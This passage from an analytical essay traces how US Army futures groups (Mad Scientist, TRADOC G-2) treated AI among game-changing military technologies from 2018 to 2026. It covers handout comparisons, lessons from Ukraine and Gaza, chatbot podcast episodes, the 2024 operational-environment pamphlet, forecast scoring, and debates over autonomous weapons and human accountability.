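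| Artificial intelligence | People and systems trading off loads | Brain-to-AI interfaces; faked voice and video; reliance on AI as a weakness |
| Computing | Protecting big data against deception | Biometric data; "reasoning machines" |
| Cyber | Nothing | Self-healing networks; machine learning |
| Chemical weapons | Nothing | Synthetic agents |
| Cannon and rocket artillery | Nothing | Autonomous guidance |
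| Missiles | Nothing | Ability to maneuver |
| Swarms/semi-autonomous | Option to disperse | Nothing |
| Hyper velocity weapons | "Potentially", of cheaper projectiles | Nothing |
| Synthetic biology | Designer babies | Artificial cells; tailored vaccines; benign microbes turned into pathogens |
| Power | Reducing consumption | Small nuclear reactors; electric vehicles; laser charging |
| Energetics | Low-energy nuclear reactions | "Tailorable" munitions |
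| Information environment | Nothing | Unmanned intelligence collection; algorithmic processing; virtual and augmented reality |

The AI entry grew from 34 words to 49, while the synthetic biology entry stayed at about 60. More importantly, the AI entry no longer describes AI only as a helpful partner. The team kept the definition of human-agent teaming, cut the sentence about sharing the load, and added two new subjects.

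One is the brain-to-AI interface, a device that would pass signals between a person's brain and a computer without hands or speech. The team wrote in the present tense that such interfaces "enable high-performance warfighting" and did not mention their limits. The idea resembles the "digital telepathy" already in the computing entry and the implanted devices that speakers discussed at Georgetown in 2017.

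The other is "weaponized information", AI that falsifies voices and video to influence politics, finance and military affairs. A reader had complained in a blog comment that the 2018 handout left out attacks on political will. The new version partly addresses that complaint, but the idea more likely came from two conferences since then where deepfakes were discussed. The team also listed a vulnerability that grows "as humans rely more on AI-driven systems", whereas at Austin it had mainly worried that soldiers would trust AI too little.

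A related warning in the 2018 computing entry, about the need to protect big data against deception, disappeared at the same time. That kind of deception involves feeding false information to machines, whereas faked video mostly fools people. Both matter to an army that uses AI to choose targets, since an enemy could paint a truck so that the software classifies it as an ambulance, even if every human in the chain behaves sensibly.

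In the robotics entry, the team added "transfer of responsibility to machines" to the vulnerability "ethics without man in the loop". The addition makes the original phrase somewhat clearer by pointing toward accountability. If a robot kills the wrong person without anyone approving the shot, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each blame another, and nobody can punish the robot. The team still listed the problem next to jamming and power supply, as if it were another technical weakness.

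The team cut the line on robots' effect on society and employment, along with designer babies. This makes the handout more strictly military, although higher crop yields are still listed. The team gave no reason for these cuts, and the two-page limit may explain some of them. Low-energy nuclear reactions (cold fusion) are also gone. Small nuclear reactors, which use ordinary fission and so rest on better-established physics, appear under power instead. It's unclear from the handouts whether the team had rejected cold fusion or only needed the space.

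The numbers should also be read with caution. The Austin list has more than 90 "spacefaring countries", while the handout from three months later has more than 70 nations operating in space. The counts may use different definitions, but the team gave no definition or source for either. The figure of more than 40 countries with military robots stayed the same for over a year.

### Counting the entries that name AI

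AI became more prominent across the whole handout, judging by the number of entries that mention it. That number doubled from three of 20 in May 2018 to six of 20 in July 2019, counting any entry whose heading or text includes AI, machine learning, "autonomy" or "autonomous". Robotics, artificial intelligence and swarms qualify in both versions. The additions in 2019 are the Internet of Things, cyber and artillery.

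The increase is real but depends on very little text. The cyber entry qualifies because the team added "machine learning", and the artillery entry because of "autonomous guidance". The Internet of Things entry has a full sentence about autonomous devices that keep working after they lose their network connection. The 2018 cyber entry already described networks that configure and protect themselves, so "machine learning" is partly a new name for something that was already there.

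A looser rule that also counts algorithms, "reasoning machines" and self-configuring networks gives a smaller relative increase. It adds computing and cyber to the original three entries in the 2018 version, making five, and computing and the information environment to the six in the 2019 version, making eight. The count then rises by 60% instead of doubling. It rises under both rules, which is a reason to believe the increase is real, but the size of the increase depends partly on the rule.

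AI spread into entries on other technologies, as a way to make a shell more accurate or a network harder to break, but neither count means that the team ranked AI higher. The handout has no ranks, and AI kept its single heading among the same 20. An artillery entry that includes autonomous guidance is still about artillery, and the team may have thought the gun's longer range mattered more. In 2015 TRADOC G-2 had given computing power a role similar to AI's in these entries, as something almost every other technology depended on.

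## War evidence, chatbots and the later reviews, 2020 to 2026

### From conferences to interviews

After 2019 the team published fewer lists from conferences and more from interviews. According to the Army Mad Scientist Initiative, its podcast began in January 2020, and its first in-person conference since 2019 was in November 2022, when historians and futurists met at the National Museum of the United States Army. The COVID-19 pandemic probably explains most of the gap between conferences.

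The notes to each podcast episode include a few "key insights" and look much like a top-ten list. They usually condense one conversation, whereas a top-ten list condenses two days of talks by many people. An insight in the notes is therefore usually one guest's view that the team thought worth repeating.

AI was a frequent subject from the start. In the Army Mad Scientist Initiative's notes for February 2020, Michael Kanaan, who helped run an AI program for the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that the military should value programming languages as it values foreign languages. In April, student researchers from the College of William and Mary described a more basic problem, which was that much of the Defense Department's data sat in separate stores that other offices couldn't reach, and nobody had vetted the data that was accessible. The 2019 handout had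 listed what AI could do for an army but not these data problems, which might prevent AI from doing it.

In March 2020, Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, expected "multiple intelligent species" on the battlefield, with humans as only one of them. He thought soldiers could hide among the huge number of connected devices. Kott made a similar forecast at a Mad Scientist panel on ground robots, covered in the U.S. Army's *The Future of Unmanned Ground Systems in the Operational Environment*. He named two trends there, that everything gains some ability to think and that everything becomes connected. The January 2018 review of the Georgia Tech conference had made almost the same claim about a "smart, connected" environment.

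The team still published some broader syntheses. Around the end of 2020 the blog ran "Artificial Intelligence: An Emerging Game Changer" and "Twelve Days of Christmas: The Best of the Mad Scientist Laboratory". "Insights from the Robotics and Autonomy Series of Virtual Events" followed a few posts later. Only the three titles are still easy to find, and they don't show what the team concluded.

No version of the game-changers handout later than July 2019 is known. No post title on the blog up to late 2024 mentions one, although a 2020 post called "Table of Future Technologies" may have served a similar purpose. The year-end reviews were also irregular. For 2017, there are the notice from the U.S. Army, TRADOC G-2's longer account and a blog retrospective on the fiscal year. The next clear example is the 2020 best-of, which, judging by its title, was a selection of posts. "The Ghost of Mad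 Scientist Past", from around the end of 2018, might be another review. The reviews are too sparse to track AI's place from year to year.

### Lessons from three wars

Between 2020 and 2024, wars in Nagorno-Karabakh, Ukraine and Gaza gave the team much more evidence of how new weapons perform against an enemy. Azerbaijan fought Armenia in Nagorno-Karabakh for 44 days in 2020 and used Turkish Bayraktar TB-2 drones to destroy air defenses. Karen Kaya, a Turkey specialist in TRADOC G-2, explained why this worked in the Army Mad Scientist Initiative's notes for September 2022. The TB-2 flies slowly and reflects little radar, so air-defense radar has trouble detecting it, and it can attack the systems meant to shoot it down. Countries without large defense budgets can also afford it.

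Kaya didn't assume the same tactics would work everywhere. Turkey had trained the Azerbaijanis to use the TB-2 drone but hadn't trained the Ukrainians, and the Ukrainians were fighting on the defensive. The TB-2 can fly autonomously or by remote control, but flying autonomously is a much smaller step than choosing targets autonomously, so the drone's success is better evidence for cheap unmanned aircraft than for AI.

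John Antal, a retired colonel who had studied both wars, thought ordinary concealment had become impossible, so an army would have to disguise its heat, radio signals and sound, and replace large command posts with small ones that move. John Spencer, a retired major who studies urban warfare, stressed older methods that a list of game-changing technologies would have left out. In the defense of Kyiv, Ukrainians flooded rivers and destroyed bridges to force Russian columns into places where they could be attacked.

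In September 2024, Wolfgang Hagarty, a former US Marine who had fought for Ukraine, said that Ukraine first turned to first-person-view drones, small aircraft flown through a video link, because it was short of artillery shells. Its troops then found that they could destroy targets with fewer drones than shells. In the same notes, the team quoted an estimate by Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that a new weapon is at its most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. This is one person's estimate, but if it is even roughly right, knowing years ahead which weapon will matter is less useful than being able to change it quickly.

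The lesson from Gaza was similar. In March 2024, Kenneth Hardy, TRADOC's liaison officer to the Israeli military, described the war as a contest between low and high technology in which Hamas used massed salvos of cheap, home-made weapons. All this supports the Austin list's argument for cheap, expendable machines.

### Chatbots on the blog

ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, became a subject of the initiative's podcast in May 2023. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. The first of two episodes that month was about a practical use, helping companies and the Army with defense contracts. Robert Solano, an Army officer who oversaw contracts at a Boeing plant, also discussed what might keep the Defense Department from adopting such tools.

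For the second episode, the team interviewed ChatGPT, which it called "Chatty Cathy", about the future of war. One answer was that AI, robotics and cyberwarfare could converge to create autonomous weapons that make decisions in real time, an idea Mad Scientist had been publishing for years. A language model learns from what people have written, so it is likely to return familiar views unless someone asks for unusual ones. This makes it a poor substitute for the dissenting outsiders the team was set up to find.

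By July the team was calling AI "an emerging game-changer technology". It also revived the "Own the Night" slogan from Austin, this time to argue that the Army must quickly adopt AI "across the force", including in classrooms and training exercises. The episode's guests, from an Army-managed research institute at the University of Southern California, reported that people were more willing to reveal confidential information to a virtual human than to a real one. That could help in training, but it would also help a foreign intelligence service.

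The most careful of these episodes described a trial at the Army War College. Joe Buffamante, a Marine officer studying there, arranged with his professors to submit three versions of each assignment: one written by a language model, one by him, and one by both together. The trial tests the main claim about human-machine teaming, that the pair does better than either alone. The Mad Scientist team had mostly taken this for granted. One student is too few to settle the question, because the result might depend on how well he writes or how much practice he has had with the model.

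In August the team suggested that the United States might exploit an enemy's overreliance on AI. The 2019 handout had listed growing reliance on AI as a vulnerability without making clear whose. This weakness applies to both sides, and an army that follows the advice to adopt AI everywhere increases its own.

### The 2024 pamphlet

TRADOC's *Operational Environment 2024-2034* (2024) is the closest thing to a successor to the early syntheses. TRADOC released it on 1 August 2024 as a complete update of the 2019 pamphlet, according to the U.S. Army's *New operational environment study focuses on large-scale combat operations* (2024). It focuses on wars between big, well-equipped forces, such as a war with China or Russia. The Mad Scientist team devoted its blog's 500th post, *Precursor to Victory* (2024), to the new pamphlet and has often quoted the pamphlet since.

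TRADOC based the pamphlet on its own analysts' study of likely enemies and recent wars, with help from other intelligence offices. By May 2024, those analysts had spent almost two years collecting insights on Ukraine, according to the Army Mad Scientist Initiative. The pamphlet is organized around twelve conditions of war, unlike the handout, which was organized around technologies. The conditions are fighting in every domain, mass and precision, uncrewed systems, huge demand for ammunition, a transparent battlefield, greater lethality, enemy efforts to keep American forces out, contested logistics, attacks on the United States itself, urban warfare, competition over information, and weapons of mass destruction.

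None of the twelve is AI. TRADOC wrote that the "speed of innovation, acquisition, and integration" of new technologies with existing equipment "will be decisive", and it didn't call any single technology decisive. An army with the better drone could still lose if it takes three years to buy a replacement that its enemy can field in three months. This fits Hagarty's account of Ukraine. But "decisive" is a strong word for one factor when the pamphlet also shows how much depends on ammunition. Russia was firing 20,000 artillery rounds a day in late 2022, and its rate fell to 5,000 when Ukraine attacked its supply lines.

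Drones are the most prominent of the three subjects. Uncrewed systems are the third condition, and TRADOC expected the Army to encounter them everywhere on the battlefield. At least 17 countries own Chinese-made combat drones. TRADOC wanted every soldier to be as familiar with counter-drone equipment as with firing a weapon, a far more specific recommendation than anything in the handout's entry on swarms. It also discussed ground robots that could enter tunnels and buildings before soldiers do, an idea the Austin list had raised for dense cities.

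Autonomy appears as a feature of other things, such as robots with "remote-controlled or autonomous limbs", rather than as a separate condition. "Battlefield automation" is one of four causes of greater lethality, along with sensors, precision strikes and massed fire. For example, Ukraine automatically assigns targets to the nearest suitable weapon. TRADOC also repeated the case for human-machine teaming in a passage on Chinese research into crews working with unmanned vessels.

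AI appears by name under battlefield transparency and information. The first passage describes how poorer armies could use open-source AI to search social media posts, phone signals and satellite images for targets. The second describes China's aim to use AI to process information, speed up decisions and control swarms. Both passages are about what adversaries might do, as one would expect from an intelligence staff, so AI's modest place is weak evidence that the Army had lost interest in it for its own forces.

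TRADOC also assumed that "revolutionary technological changes" affecting large-scale combat were unlikely through 2034. It presented this as one of four assumptions needed to frame the study, not as a finding. The assumption seems to back away from the handout's forecast of "exponential change" and is closer to the 2019 pamphlet's forecast that revolutionary game changers would come only after 2035. The document contains little about what would follow if the assumption is wrong.

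The handout's less fashionable entries, such as cannon and chemical weapons, have held up comparatively well. They may have seemed out of place beside quantum computers in 2018. The 2024 pamphlet describes massed artillery at length and cites Ukrainian records of more than 750 Russian uses of toxic chemicals in one month. Most often, Russian forces used drones, a cheap new delivery method, to drop grenades of riot-control agent.

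### Forecasts that someone could score

Five Army War College students took a different approach in a study for the intelligence director of Army Futures Command. *The Convergence of “Exciting” Technologies Between 2030 and 2040* (Casiano, Dempsey and colleagues, 2021) began with 171 technologies and selected 17 that were little known, militarily relevant and still developing. AI isn't among the 17, but the students were looking for technologies their reader might not have heard of, so they may still have thought it important.

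The students stated likelihoods with terms such as "likely" and "highly likely", taken from a standard list of probability words. They also graded the reliability of each source and rated their analytic confidence, which is how far they trusted their own estimates. An analyst might think a technology 70% likely to arrive but have low confidence in that figure because the only sources are company press releases. The students rated their confidence in the main findings as moderate, partly because they weren't experts and had limited time.

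Some of their subjects overlap with the handout's.

| Subject | Handout, July 2019 | Casiano and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital telepathy | Named under computing | Limited everyday use likely by 2030; wider military use by 2040 |
| Invisibility | "Cloaking" | Perfect light-bending material likely within 10 years; first military use 2035–2040 |
| Links between brains and computers | Brain-to-AI interfaces "enable high-performance warfighting" | Mesh implants in the brain likely to be used in humans between 2030 and 2040 |
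| Printing | 3D printing of parts and semiconductors | Printed objects that change shape highly likely in commercial and military use by 2030 |

The dates make the second set of claims much easier to challenge. In November 2023, the physicist Andrea Alù told the Army Mad Scientist Initiative that materials without a power source can't make an object fully transparent, and that the problem gets worse as the object gets larger. This is a direct reason to doubt a forecast of "perfect" invisibility by about 2031, but it is hard to use against the single word "cloaking", which could mean anything from a better camouflage net to an invisible tank.

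The main objection to lists without probabilities is that nobody can score them. One common scoring method subtracts 1 from the forecast probability if the event happened, or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. A forecaster who gave a technology an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it arrives and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower average over many forecasts is better. The handout gives no probabilities, so its team can't use scores to learn whether it tends to be too excited about biology, say, or too cautious about drones.

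Forecasts that use probability words can still be hard to judge. Casiano and colleagues thought it highly likely that researchers would develop "elementary wireless capabilities to control human thoughts" within three to five years. The deadline passed in April 2026, but people could reasonably disagree about what counts as elementary. TRADOC's 2024 pamphlet falls somewhere between the two approaches. Some of its forecasts are quite easy to check, such as that China will "probably" have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2033.

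The reply to this objection is that the lists were meant to widen people's thinking. In June 2023, the Army Mad Scientist Initiative described crowdsourcing as a way to diversify thought and challenge conventional assumptions. Its guest that month, Grant Rafter of Air Force Futures, explained how imagined futures can be useful even if nobody scores them. His office had described four worlds of 2040, including one of growth and one of collapse, so that planners could test a plan against each and find where it fails. For example, a planner might discover that a base has no defense against drones, which is worth knowing even if the imagined world never arrives.

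This defense fits Perkins's wish to describe the future without predicting it. But widening people's thinking can also be measured. The team could ask planners to list threats before and after reading a handout, then count the new threats that experts judge serious. Nothing published suggests the team has tried this.

### Agents, autonomous weapons and the new command

The podcast made bolder claims about AI in 2025. The Army Mad Scientist Initiative's notes for one episode open with an article from the magazine War on the Rocks on "agentic warfare", the use of AI agents that act without constant supervision. The article predicted that agents would produce options for a crisis in seconds, compared with 24 to 72 hours in a traditional decision cycle, and that moving first would be "overwhelmingly decisive". Less than a year earlier, TRADOC had called the speed of adopting technology in general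 "decisive". An early lead in agents may not last if countermeasures arrive as quickly as they do in Ukraine. The episode's guest, Jonathan Pan, had founded a company that makes AI tools for Army planners, so he had a commercial reason to think the change was urgent.

Another episode that year was about weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator. Its guest, Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University, asked whether a machine should decide if a person lives or dies. The notes quote the Defense Department's policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and doesn't prohibit such weapons. The meaning of "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, so it is not one of the "absolute boundaries" requested in the Austin list.

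The team also tried AI for its own work. Billy Barry of the Army War College had built a digital wargame on ChatGPT, with rules meant to make its output predictable, and two experienced wargamers from TRADOC G-2 tested it. The notes describe the system as free from "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce as if they were true. A trial by two people is far too small to support that claim, though it can show that a game is easy to learn.

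Meanwhile the Army was replacing TRADOC. TRADOC's commanding general wrote in its study *How Russia Fights in Large-Scale Combat Operations* that TRADOC was preparing to set up the Transformation and Training Command. That study and a companion on China build on the 2024 pamphlet and its twelve conditions, which seem to have replaced the handout as the staff's standard short list. Mad Scientist and its blog and podcast moved to the new command. According to the Army Mad Scientist Initiative, the podcast reached episode 119 in April 2026 with an interview about China's view of hybrid warfare.

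Kott, by then no longer chief scientist, gave the "black swan" talk that opened the new speaker series on 28 April. Small Wars Journal reported that he also discussed how the Army could bring its scientists, reformers and futurists closer together. A list is an awkward way to prepare for black swans, since a technology on everyone's list is no longer much of a surprise. Adapting quickly probably matters more, and the 2024 pamphlet also emphasized it.

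The blog was still publishing that autumn, including on subjects other than technology. *Sabotage as a Service* (Chauhan, 2026) describes how Russia has revived a Soviet method of sabotage with digital tools. Dorsel Boyer, one of the two wargamers who had tested Barry's game, wrote the analysis, and Chauhan posted it.

On 8 October the blog returned to AI with *The Evolution of the Loop* (Chauhan, 2026), an essay by James Giordano and Elise Annett on command and control. They start from the "OODA loop", the strategist John Boyd's model of a decision as four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. AI can now contribute to every step by combining sensor data, recognizing patterns, recommending actions and guiding the machines that carry them out. Giordano and Annett call the result "cognitive compression", in which the time between sensing a target and acting on it becomes so short that a person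 can hardly intervene meaningfully.

TRADOC G-2 had made much the same argument about speed in January 2018. Giordano and Annett add evidence from a current war, citing systems in Ukraine that navigate, identify targets, adapt and kill with less and less continuous human oversight. In May 2018 a reader of the handout had guessed that unmanned systems would find and engage targets together without an operator in seven or eight years. The essay's description comes close to that, although it describes only a reduction in human oversight. Giordano and Annett also think the change "may be transformational" for the Army, which fits poorly with TRADOC's assumption two years earlier that revolutionary change was unlikely.

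They propose a framework called Synthesized Command and Control, in which a commander directs a mixed system of people and machines and makes fewer individual decisions. In its introduction, the team promises that the commander's intent and moral accountability will "remain firmly in human hands". That is hard to reconcile with cognitive compression. If nobody has time to stop a particular strike, the human decision has to come earlier, when the commander chooses the area, the kinds of target and the conditions under which the machines may fire. The commander can then be responsible for those limits, but may not be able to foresee every strike the machines make within them.
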